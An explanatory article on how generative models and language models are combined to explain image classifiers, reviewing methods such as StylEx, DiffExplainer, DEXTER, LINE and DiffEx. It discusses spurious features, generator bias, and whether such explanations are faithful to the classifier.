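# Using generative models to explain image classifiers, and how far the explanations can be trusted

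## Why generated images are used to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Many of the classifiers that researchers study were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier learns to tell classes apart through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of the labels come out right. A person can't tell from the weights why the network classifies a given picture as a dog sled, so several methods test the network on new pictures instead. A generative model (the *generator*) produces or edits an image, the classifier under study (the *target classifier*) scores it, and a language model describes the pattern in the scores.

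For an image $I$ the target classifier computes one number per class, the class score or *logit* $S_c(I)$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(I) = \frac{\exp S_c(I)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(I)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The probability of "dog sled" can rise because its own logit rises or merely because the logits for other classes fall, so explanation methods often work with the logits.

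A classifier's high accuracy does not show which features its predictions depend on. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows ten photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet classifiers label all ten "hummingbird". The feeder is a *spurious feature*, one that a classifier uses because it accompanied the class in training, although it does not define the class. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi give fingers as an example for the class "band aid". They asked crowd workers to judge the five most influential internal features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, and for 93 classes the workers found at least one feature that belonged to the background or to another object.

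### What a heat map leaves out

The most common visual explanation is a heat map laid over the input image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a version that colours each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score $S_c$ with respect to that pixel. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network and no data beyond the image.

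A heat map shows only a location. In an example from *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021), a heat map for a skin-cancer classifier may highlight the lesion, as any dermatologist would expect, without showing whether colour, texture or inflammation made the difference. Heat maps are even less informative about properties that have no location of their own, such as size. Even a location can be ambiguous. Singla and Feizi show a photograph of a cougar behind wires in which the heat map for one internal feature covers both the animal and the wires. They resolved this by altering the image to strengthen the feature's response, which made the wires more prominent.

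Collecting more real photographs helps only up to a point, because properties that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. If a unit in the network responds to pictures of lawn mowers on grass, we cannot tell from those pictures alone whether the grass contributes. To test this, somebody has to find or make an image of a lawn mower without grass, or of grass without a lawn mower.

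### Two kinds of search

*Activation maximisation* starts from no particular photograph. It searches for an image to which a chosen class score, or a unit inside the network, responds as strongly as possible. Simonyan and colleagues wrote the search for a class $c$ as

$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The procedure resembles training turned around: the weights stay fixed, and the gradient changes the pixels. When they maximised the probability $P_c$ in place of the logit, the resulting images were less distinct, as one would expect if the search can succeed by pushing the other classes down.

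A *counterfactual image* answers a question about one picture: what is the least that would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer? For an input $x$ and an alternative class $c'$,

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k S_k(x') = c'$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, let $d$ count the regions that they had to replace with regions from a real photograph of the other class. For a crested auklet that might have been a red-faced cormorant, their method picked out the beak. A heat map could equally well have marked the crown or the neck, which the two birds largely share.

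Neither formula requires that a person be able to interpret the resulting image. A small, carefully computed disturbance can change the predicted class without visibly changing the image, and it fully satisfies the second formula. For the first, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a search can produce unrecognisable images. They mutated images at random and kept whichever scored highest. With a classifier of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that the network labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of pixel mutations, the median confidence was only 21.59%, though for 45 classes the search found images above 99%. When they restricted the search to regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations,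 but nobody would recognise the images without being told the class.

Searching for an image that a classifier assigns to a given class can produce something unrecognizable, partly because almost none of the vast number of possible images look like photographs. The search also only has to produce features that distinguish the class from other classes. One image evolved to be classified as a starfish contained the orange of the animal and the blue of water, but no starfish. Such images carry information about the classifier, and the blue may be a sign that it relies on a spurious feature, but a person has to know the class beforehand to see this.

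### A learned prior

Researchers first tried to tame the search with hand-made rules that favoured natural-looking images, for instance by blurring the picture between steps or penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the rules with a second network. Their deep generator network $G$ had learned to turn a list of numbers, the code $y$, into an image that resembles an ImageNet photograph. The search then runs over codes:

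$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the response of the chosen unit $h$ in the target classifier. The gradient passes from that unit back through the classifier and the image to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The search can reach only images that $G$ can generate, so the results look like table lamps, candles and birds. The image for "lawn mower" contained grass, and the paper takes this as a reason to be more confident that the unit had learned to respond to grass.

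That inference may be wrong, because a generator that has learned from photographs of lawn mowers on grass might add the grass by itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested more generally whether the pictures reflect what activates the unit or the generator's prior. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of spoiled images. They cut the spoiled images into quarters and shuffled them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. With the same generator, the pictures produced for the spoiled classes showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail. The prior had evidently not overridden the classifier on layout, colour or sharpness. The experiment did not test whether the generator adds the grass, because none of the three changes altered which objects appear together.

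In the same work, the researchers also found that image quality fell when the target classifier had a different architecture from the network on which the generator had been trained, so a poor image could reflect a mismatch between the two models. They found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded to an image and how recognisable the image was, and they chose their settings by image quality.

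### StylEx: one generator per classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a Google system that uses a learned generator to make counterfactual images. The generator is StyleGAN2, a type of GAN (generative adversarial network), which is trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN2 has internal settings called style coordinates, many of which control one visible property each, such as whether a cat's mouth is open or a face has glasses.

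An ordinary GAN is trained without the classifier, so its settings need not match the properties the classifier uses. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in training. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and the training loss penalizes any difference between the classifier's scores for the original image and its reconstruction. A search procedure then shifts each style coordinate up and down over many images, records the average change in the classifier's logit and picks the coordinate with the largest effect. It sets aside the images on which that coordinate made a large difference and repeats the search on the rest.

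The value of the special training depended heavily on the subject. The test was how many images changed class when the system altered at most ten coordinates:

| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The choice of generator hardly mattered for faces, but it was decisive for retinas. The ordinary GAN had learned to generate only healthy eyes, so none of its settings could have revealed what the classifier treats as disease. An explanation built on that GAN would have shown no signs of disease because of the generator's limits, whatever the classifier had learned.

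StylEx numbers the coordinates it finds but doesn't name them, so people have to compare the before-and-after pictures and decide what changed. In a user study, participants described each change in one to four words, and for every coordinate except one their descriptions shared a common word. Everyone wrote "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. This part of the study used faces, cats and dogs because laypeople know them well. Retinal coordinates would need an ophthalmologist to describe them. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) gives this manual labelling and the need to train a new GAN for every classifier as reasons to use another kind of generator.

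### Diffusion models and the models around them

A text-to-image diffusion model learns from captioned pictures. During training a program adds random noise to each picture, anywhere from a trace to so much that nothing else remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise, given the spoiled picture and its caption. Generation runs in the opposite direction:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt, say "a photo of a dog sled", into a set of vectors.
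2. The program starts from pure random noise.
3. The network estimates, with the prompt vectors as guidance, which part of the current picture is noise, and the program removes some of it.
4. The third step repeats, from a handful of times to several dozen, until a clean picture remains.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and then expands the result to full size. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce fifty different pictures of a dog sled. The network fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, based on regularities in its training pictures. A systematic tendency of this kind is called *generator bias*. For example, if a prompt for a dog sled doesn't mention the weather, the picture will very likely show snow. The same model can also serve as an *editor* of existing photographs.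 It either adds noise to the photograph or works back to a noise pattern that would reproduce it, then removes the noise under a changed prompt.

Three other kinds of model are used alongside the generator. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained together to place a picture and a fitting caption close to each other in one numerical space. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder to process prompts, and the distance between a picture and a phrase in that space is a rough automatic measure of whether the picture shows what the phrase names. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text; one used to describe pictures is called a *captioner*. A large language model handles only text, and can list candidate properties or condense fifty captions into a paragraph.

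A diffusion model is controlled with a phrase, so every change it makes is already labeled, and one generator can be used for all classifiers. But a general-purpose diffusion model has usually learned nothing from the target classifier, like the ordinary GAN in the StylEx comparison. Its far broader training may make up for that with images of faces and dog sleds, but there is less reason to assume so with images of retinas.

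### Three jobs, and a dog sled in the snow

Current pipelines use generative models to propose *concepts* (visual properties that people can name), render them as images, and describe the results. Systems divide this work differently. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt whose images raise the class score, then captions those images. In Kazimi and colleagues' system, a vision-language model lists attributes and an image editor adds them to photographs.

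Suppose a classifier identifies dog sleds by the snow around them. The example is invented but plausible, since Carnemolla and colleagues report that none of the five most active internal features for "dog sled" in one ImageNet classifier included a sled. A pipeline that tests a list of candidate concepts, such as huskies, harnesses, fir trees and people in parkas, can find this fault only if the list also includes snow. A language model would probably suggest snow, but it might miss a less obvious cue, such as a low sun or a bluish cast, and later stages can't test a concept that isn't on the list.

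Next the generator renders the concept. It might draw fifty empty snowfields. The *activation score* is the share of these that the classifier labels "dog sled", and it measures how strongly snow alone leads the classifier to that label. Or an editor might change the snow in a real photograph of a dog sled to grass, to see whether the score falls. Both methods can produce flawed images. Some of the snowfields may contain a dog team, because snow and dog teams appeared together so often in the training pictures. The editor may also brighten the sky or change the dogs' coats when it removes the snow. After such an *entangled edit*, a drop in the score would have several possible causes.

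In the last step, a captioner describes the images that scored highly, and a language model uses the captions to write a report, such as "The classifier relies on snow." If the captioner mentions a sled that is not in the picture (a *hallucination*), the report may conclude that the classifier recognises sleds after all. The opposite error, a report that isn't based on the captions, is harder to catch, because the language model was trained on a lot of text about dog sleds and could have written the sentence about snow without any captions.

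An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what drives the classifier's output, and its *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds to a reader. The two have to be kept separate because an accurate explanation may sound absurd, while a false one may match what people already believe, for example that carelessly collected training data mostly shows sleds in snow.

An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) shows why it is hard to judge an explanation by reading it. The experiment used a classifier deliberately trained on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. This is a *planted bias*, so the right explanation is known in advance. The explanations helped the 27 participants. Before seeing them, 12 participants named snow as something the classifier might be using; afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to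 three. Yet on 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, so it may have learned only brightness in that part of the frame. A person or a captioner would call this "snow", but a classifier that responds to brightness will also make mistakes on pale sand, and readers of a report that mentions only snow would not know to expect them.

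In 2019, Goyal and colleagues raised a related concern about an earlier system that used a separately trained model to produce explanations. Such a model may not be faithful to the classifier it is supposed to explain. Their own method avoided a second model by copying regions within the target classifier's internal features. In the dog-sled pipeline, the classifier contributes the scores, but the list of candidates, the snowfields and the final sentence come from elsewhere.

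## Pipelines that search for a revealing prompt

The dog-sled pipeline started from a list of candidate concepts, so it did not test any cue missing from that list. Some systems search for the concepts instead. They generate an image from a prompt, score it with the target classifier, and change the prompt to raise the score. Two of the three systems below need no photographs because they generate every image from scratch.

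### DiffExplainer: a prompt without words

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) applies the search behind Nguyen and colleagues' deep generator network to a text-to-image diffusion model. The vectors that represent a prompt don't have to belong to real words, so a program can start from arbitrary numbers and adjust them by gradient descent to produce a *soft prompt*. The shortest soft prompt consists of a start marker, one adjustable vector and an end marker.

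If $G(z,t)$ is the image that the model generates from starting noise $z$ and soft prompt $t$, the search for class $c$ is

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log P_c(G(z,t))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over starting noise. To explain a unit $h$ inside the network, the search maximises its response $\Phi_h(G(z,t))$. The classifier, the text encoder and the diffusion model all stay fixed. Every step uses fresh noise, because a vector fitted to one noise pattern loses the ability to produce varied pictures. The gradient must also pass back through every denoising step, so the researchers used a latent consistency model, a fast variant of a diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps.

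For CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the search for "flagpole" produced the US flag, and the search for "dog sled" produced dogs, snow and trees. The search for "bee" produced flowers with no bee, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' generator kept producing bees for that class. The newer image of flowers is more informative than the lawn mower on grass because, if the classifier labels it "bee", a bee can't be the reason.

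Pennisi and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since the older generator can produce only the kind of image it learned from, whereas text embeddings allow a broader range. That is plausible, but a diffusion model is also limited by the pictures it learned from, even if the limit is wider. They also report that the search is unstable and, depending on the random start, can get stuck and produce unclear images. The flowers are therefore one high-scoring answer among possibly several.

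They also tried to detect spurious features automatically. For each of a class's five most influential internal features, they searched for a prompt that raised both the feature and the class probability, then generated ten images. Two other models located and outlined anything that matched the class name. If the outlined share of the image averaged below a threshold, the system labeled the feature spurious. The researchers compared the results for 90 ImageNet classes with human labels from Singla and Feizi. For animals, agreement exceeded 80% where people had judged all or none of the five features spurious, but it fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture.

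Pennisi and colleagues blame the labels, which people assigned from heat maps and altered photographs. Another possible cause is the search itself. In a mixed class, the object raises the class probability too, so the generator can satisfy that half of the objective by drawing the object, even when the feature under study responds to the background. The system would then count a spurious feature as genuine.

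A soft prompt also has no readable wording. One variant of the method forces the adjustable vector to match a vocabulary entry, and for "bee" it produced "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER, from an overlapping team, extends this variant to whole phrases.

### DEXTER: a search over real words

DEXTER uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to choose the words of the prompt. BERT, CLIP's text encoder, the diffusion model and the target classifier are all frozen. The search trains only a soft prompt for BERT, which in the standard setting is one vector of 768 numbers. Each step runs as follows:

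1. The program places the soft prompt in front of a sentence with six blanks: "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___".
2. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank. Left alone, it would favour the words that usually fit such a sentence, and the soft prompt shifts those preferences.
3. The program picks one word per blank and translates it into CLIP's vocabulary.
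4. CLIP's text encoder processes the sentence, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates one image in four denoising steps.
5. The classifier scores the image, and the gradient updates the soft prompt.

Picking a word is an obstacle for gradient descent, because a slight change in BERT's scores usually leaves the choice as it was. The standard remedy is the *Gumbel-softmax*. If $l_{i,j}$ is BERT's score for word $j$ in blank $i$, the program adds a random number $g_{i,j}$ to each score and takes the highest:

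$$o_i = \text{one-hot}\Big(\arg\max_j\,(l_{i,j} + g_{i,j})\Big)$$

The vector $o_i$ has a 1 for the chosen word and zeros elsewhere. When computing the gradient, the program treats the choice as a smooth blend of all the words, so the gradient shows which scores to raise. The random numbers also vary the words tried from one step to the next.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries and CLIP's has 49,408, and they overlap only partly. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore multiply $o_i$ by a translation matrix $M$, which has a row for each BERT entry and a column for each CLIP entry. If a BERT entry has a match in CLIP's vocabulary, its row has a single 1, in the matching column. Otherwise the row is all zeros, and choosing that word for the blank adds nothing meaningful to the prompt, so the search learns to avoid it.

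The main loss rewards a strong response from the $K$ outputs or internal units under study:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(n_k), \qquad \ell(n_k) = \begin{cases} -\log n_k & \text{if } n_k \text{ is a class probability} \\ -n_k & \text{if } n_k \text{ is the response of an internal unit} \end{cases}$$

In preliminary experiments this loss was not enough. The gradient had to travel back through the classifier, the diffusion model, the text encoder and BERT, and by the time it reached the soft prompt it was often too small to be useful. The researchers added a second loss with a shorter path. For each blank, the program records the words it has tried and the average activation loss that followed each of them. The word with the best average so far becomes the blank's *pseudo-label* $y_i$, a provisional right answer. Averaging keeps a word from winning on the strength of one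 lucky image. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log s_{i,y_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of blanks and $s_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that BERT assigns to the pseudo-label.

The second loss mattered a great deal. Carnemolla and colleagues compared versions by their activation scores, using 100 images from each final prompt. With six blanks, the mean score was 11.8% without the pseudo-labels and 75.4% with them. With one blank, it rose from 23.7% to 43.9%. The gradient through the image generator evidently achieves little by itself, and much of the progress comes from trying words and recording which ones worked. The classifier still guides the search, since its scores determine which words count as successes, but BERT influences which words are tried.

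Increasing the soft prompt from one vector to ten lowered the mean score on eight classes from 87.8% to 44.5%. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that the extra vectors weaken the already faint signal from the classifier. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

To produce a written explanation, DEXTER searches for up to 5,000 steps and collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, describes each image in one sentence. A second instance of the same model receives the captions and the class name, and writes a report that must end by stating whether the class is biased. This second instance isn't given the images, the classifier's scores, or any information about images the classifier rejected. If the classifier rejects most pictures of people with dark glasses but accepts a few in which the person also has a beard,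 the captions will mention the beards but won't show how often the glasses alone had failed.

### What the class name achieves by itself

The simplest way to get an image that a classifier will label as a tiger is to prompt the generator for a tiger. Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's prompts with this simple prompt, with descriptions written by ChatGPT, and with captions of DiffExplainer's images. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist small changes to the pixels. They used 30 classes. In 15, people had judged all five of the most influential features spurious, and in the other 15 all five were *core* features, meaning they belonged to the object itself. The table gives mean activation scores.

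| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Caption of DiffExplainer's images | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

On the core classes, the prompts found by the search score only 1.5 points higher than the class name alone. Eight of the 15 classes, including tiger, lion and daisy, score 100% when the prompt is just the name. The generator learned what a tiger looks like from captioned pictures. A search that produces a tiger shows that the classifier recognises the generator's version, but not whether the classifier relies on the stripes, the face or the tall grass.

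Almost all of the gain comes from the spurious classes, where the score rises by 20 points. A better prompt should help there, because a classifier that relies on the surroundings may misclassify a picture of the object alone. The prompt "A picture of a puck" scored 0%, possibly because this classifier relies on ice and players. But scores vary widely within the group, with standard deviations of 39 points for the class name and 31 for DEXTER, so 15 classes give only a rough estimate of the gain. When the researchers generated new images from DEXTER's final prompts for a few classes, "miniskirt" scored 97%, compared with 19% for its class name, while "volleyball" scored 55%, compared with 66%.

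A class name may score low because the classifier needs more than the object, or because the generator drew the wrong thing. "A picture of a space bar" scored 6%, and the generator could easily have drawn a bar in outer space instead of the keyboard key that the ImageNet class refers to. "Howler monkey" scored 0%, perhaps because the classifier needs foliage around the animal, or because Stable Diffusion draws a different kind of monkey. If a longer prompt raises the score, it may have revealed a spurious feature or only corrected the drawing.

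High scores can also mislead. With only the class name as the prompt, "dog sled" scored 98% and "patio" 100%, although all the leading features of both classes are spurious. The generator can add snow or a garden that the prompt doesn't mention, so the classifier may be responding to the surroundings even though the prompt names only the object. In one run for "patio", DEXTER's leading word moved from "head" and "book" through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace", and ended at "patio". The search had found an excellent prompt, but the word doesn't reveal the spurious features.

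The comparison also favours DEXTER because it chose its words to raise this classifier's score with this generator, while the class names and ChatGPT descriptions were not tuned that way. DiffExplainer's score is low partly because the method optimises a soft prompt, but the table scores new images made from captions of its pictures. The score therefore measures how much of the effect remains after the pictures are put into words, and is only weak evidence of how strongly the original pictures activate the classifier.

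Carnemolla and colleagues also used CLIP to rate the images themselves, by checking whether each was closer to the phrase "Good photo" or "Bad photo". DEXTER's images averaged 0.94, DiffExplainer's 0.89, and those from Nguyen and colleagues' deep generator network 0.74. The target classifier isn't used in this measure, so it shows that DEXTER's images look better but not whether they explain anything.

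### LINE: a language model proposes the next word

If much of DEXTER's progress comes from remembering which words worked, a program could keep the record and do without the gradient. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, do this for single units inside a network. They give the record to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask it for a better concept. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model reads a scoreboard of concepts and their scores, gives a short justification, and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
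2. Stable Diffusion XL, a newer and larger version of Stable Diffusion, generates five images of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The target network processes the images, and the program records the unit's responses.
4. The average response becomes the concept's score, and the program adds it to the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in one phrase. The program scores that phrase too and returns the concept with the highest score. To fill the initial scoreboard, Zaigrajew and colleagues measure the unit's response to 50 real photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They take the five best class names and five random ones, then score all ten again on generated images.

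A unit in a scene-classification network illustrates the process. On the initial scoreboard, "pool table" scored highest (0.88), followed by "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model first proposed "parallel bars" (0.35), then "flat surface" (0.11), and in the third round "weightlifting" (1.46). The seven later proposals all scored far lower. They included "iron" and "weighted axis", as well as "dumbbell" and "barbell" again, although the instructions forbid repeating a concept. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

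"Weightlifting" may be an incomplete answer. Pool tables had activated the unit more strongly than dumbbells, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the language model focused on the most promising direction and neglected others. A unit can respond to several unrelated things, and a search for one best concept will tend to report only one of them.

DEXTER needs access to the classifier's weights and a chain of differentiable models because it uses a gradient. LINE needs only the unit's response, so it can use newer image generators without computing a gradient through them. Its language model can also move from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting" in one step because it has learned how the words are related. The drawback is that these learned associations determine what LINE tests. If a classifier relies on a combination of things the language model doesn't associate, ten proposals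 are unlikely to include it.

The initial scoreboard matters even more. On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of the units, and the rest of the winners were ImageNet class names already on the scoreboard. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a unit that seems to respond to graduation clothing, for which LINE found only weakly activating concepts. They attribute the failure partly to a scoreboard full of unrelated class names and partly to the feature being hard to put into words.

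How much the iterations help depends on the test. One benchmark generates images for each label and measures how often they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. The score rose from 0.90 for the best initial class name to 0.95 for the full search, where 0.5 is chance. A second test uses only real photographs and correlates the unit's responses with a separate vision-language model's ratings of how well the label fits each photograph. The correlation was about 0.045 for the initial class names and 0.047 for the full search. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that they designed LINE's score to match the first kind of test. The search finds concepts whose generated images activate the unit more strongly, but those concepts are hardly better at predicting its responses to photographs in general.

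The benchmark also uses Stable Diffusion XL, the same generator as LINE. With another generator, FLUX.1, LINE's first score fell from 0.95 to 0.93, while the correlation stayed about the same. Part of LINE's advantage on the benchmark therefore comes from using the same generator, although the FLUX.1 version still beat the earlier labelling methods.

In a comparison on internal features of ImageNet classes, LINE's images activated the units more strongly on average than DEXTER's, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. DiffExplainer did best on this measure, although it had finished last in the comparison of captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its strong activations to visual noise that the gradient can exploit but people can't interpret. That would fit both results, since a caption would leave out the noise. However, the results would look the same if the images contained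 a texture that the classifier really uses but the caption doesn't name.

### What a short prompt can express

Every step towards readable explanations reduces what the search can find. DiffExplainer's vector can in principle represent a shade or a texture that has no name. DEXTER can only fill a fixed sentence with words that appear in both vocabularies. LINE's concepts can be any phrase of up to three words.

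The number of blanks alone makes a large difference, as indicated by the rise from 43.9% with DEXTER's one-word prompts to 75.4% with its six-word prompts. One word can't combine a swimmer with a mask and blue water, while six words can list them all, joined by "with" and "and". The sentence still has no place for where things are, how large they are, or what is absent. The wolf classifier that responded to a pale area at the bottom of the picture would probably yield "snow", because six words in that sentence can't confine the brightness to the lower edge.

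The generator restricts the search further. LINE's language model can propose "weighted axis", but the image generator cannot reliably depict one, so the low score of 0.16 may be due more to the generated images than to the unit. A pipeline's *coverage* is the set of concepts it can both name and render correctly. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect limited coverage to be a particular problem for medical and satellite images, where both the language model and the generator may lack the relevant concepts. A search can then return a readable phrase with a respectable score even though it could never have tested the feature that matters.

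## Pipelines that edit images and measure the change

A picture generated from scratch differs from any other in many ways, so it is hard to tell which of them produced a high score. These pipelines instead score a photograph, change one property, score the edited version, and attribute the difference in score to the change. StylEx did this by changing unnamed settings of a GAN. Later systems use diffusion models and differ mainly in how they decide what to change.

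### DiffEx: searching a list of concepts from the top

Kazimi and colleagues call their system DiffEx. It requires a target classifier and some sample photographs, and it trains nothing. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives a few photographs from the subject area, a description of the task and examples of the desired output. It writes a hierarchy of concepts. For faces, the broad group "mouth features" branches into "beard" and "mustache", and "beard" branches into types such as "goatee" and "Balbo beard".
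2. LEDITS++, an editing method for diffusion models, applies a concept to each photograph using Stable Diffusion XL. A text instruction adds or removes the concept.
3. The target classifier scores the edited photographs.
4. A search follows the highest-scoring branches down to more specific concepts.

GPT-4 chooses the concepts and Stable Diffusion XL renders them. The classifier's scores only determine which branches of GPT-4's list the search explores.

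Kazimi and colleagues give two scoring formulas. Let $g(x_i, s)$ be photograph $x_i$ after an edit with concept $s$. The influence of the concept on class $c$ is the average size of the change in the logit over $N$ photographs:

$$I(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,S_c(g(x_i,s)) - S_c(x_i)\,\big|$$

The formula averages the absolute values of the changes, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose one edit changes the logits of four photographs by +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4, and another raises all four by 0.4. Both have an influence of 0.4, although only the second consistently raises the logit. The formula also includes any change caused by the editing process itself. Running the editor without a concept would measure that change, but the formula doesn't subtract it.

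The search uses a simpler score:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i,s))$$

Here $C$ is the classifier's score for the class under study. The formula doesn't include the original photographs' scores, so a concept can rank highly because those scores were already high before the edit. A concept that lowers the score ranks at the bottom, however strong its effect. Finding both what makes a face look older and what makes it look younger would therefore require a separate search for each class.

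### A small search by hand

DiffEx needs a search because there are too many combinations of concepts to test them all. A list of 100 concepts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and every test requires editing all the photographs. DiffEx uses a *beam search*, which keeps only the best few candidates at each level, up to a number called the beam width $B$. A top-level concept must also reach a threshold $\delta$, and a more specific concept is kept only if it scores higher than its parent.

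In this invented example, four photographs have an average score of 0.30 for "old" before editing. The beam width is two and the threshold is 0.35. After the editor adds facial hair, the classifier gives the four faces 0.45, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.60, so $f = 2.00/4 = 0.50$. The other scores are calculated the same way. Kazimi and colleagues' listing of the algorithm doesn't specify how to refill the beam below the top level, so the example keeps the best two again.

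| Level | Concept | Score for "old" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facial hair | 0.50 | Kept |
| 1 | Eyewear | 0.46 | Kept |
| 1 | Hair colour | 0.33 | Below the threshold |
| 1 | Headwear | 0.31 | Below the threshold |
| 2 | Balbo beard | 0.62 | Kept, higher than facial hair |
| 2 | Full beard | 0.48 | Dropped, lower than facial hair |
| 2 | Reading glasses | 0.58 | Kept, higher than eyewear |
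| 2 | Sunglasses | 0.36 | Dropped, lower than eyewear |
| 2 | Grey hair | (0.80) | Never tested |

The search returns "Balbo beard" after 32 edits. It misses grey hair, which would have scored 0.80, because the parent category, "hair colour", scored only 0.33. The instruction "hair colour" doesn't specify a colour, so the editor might make one person blond and another auburn, which would probably have little effect on the classifier's estimates of their ages. The parent's score therefore depends on which colours the editor picks, and a poor choice makes the search skip every colour in the category.

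Another weakness of the rule is that the final answer names only the strongest concept along a path and can leave out others that the classifier also depends on. The full beard raised the average from 0.30 to 0.48, a large effect, but the search dropped it because facial hair in general scored 0.50.

Combinations of concepts are even harder to find. Kazimi and colleagues report that changing lip colour or eye makeup alone hardly affected a classifier of perceived age, while changing both made it rate the person as much younger. If each concept falls below the threshold by itself, a strict version of the search never tests the pair. A wider beam and a lower threshold would help, but would require more edits.

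Grey hair may be a real example. "Hair" came last of the ten concepts listed in Kazimi and colleagues' ranking for the age classifier, with an average score difference of 0.10. But grey hair and eyeglasses together strongly raised the perceived age, more than either did alone.

### What DiffEx found

Eyebrows (0.74), makeup (0.50) and moustaches (0.47) topped the age ranking. Beards scored only 0.15 as a category, but a Balbo beard added more to the perceived age than a full beard. Facewear ranked ninth at 0.11, whereas glasses were the top coordinate that StylEx found for its own age classifier. The two classifiers differ, so both rankings may be right.

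The scores also depend on how thoroughly the editor carries out each instruction. For each subject area, Kazimi and colleagues adjusted a setting that controls how much of the picture an edit may affect. The scoring formula doesn't correct for differences in the size of edits. If the editor redraws eyebrows boldly and changes hair only slightly, eyebrows will rank higher even if the classifier is equally sensitive to both.

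Some of the findings suggest faults in the classifiers. Adding a collar made a classifier much more likely to label an animal a dog. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats in the training photographs, which would make the collar a spurious feature. DiffEx also works on whole scenes, which the GANs in earlier systems handled poorly. Adding a tractor or a dirt road made the classifier more likely to label a place rural, and removing caviar or the decoration on the plate made it more likely to label a meal fast food.

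The medical findings are less informative than they appear. For retinal scans, the leading concepts were glaucoma (0.43) and subretinal haemorrhage (0.42). Glaucoma is a disease, so its effect on the score for disease explains little. The target classifier, FLAIR, is a vision-language model that compares scans with written descriptions such as "no hemorrhages, microaneurysms, or exudates". Haemorrhages and exudates (deposits that leak from blood vessels) are therefore part of how FLAIR defines the classes. The leaf-health ranking has the same problem because one of its concepts is "leaf disease" (0.77).

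In a separate experiment, Kazimi and colleagues added 100 edited faces to the 1,000 photographs used to train an age classifier. Reported accuracy for people with bangs rose from 68% to 96%. The edited images evidently helped, but 100 unedited photographs of people with bangs might have helped as much, and the gain doesn't confirm the ranking of concepts.

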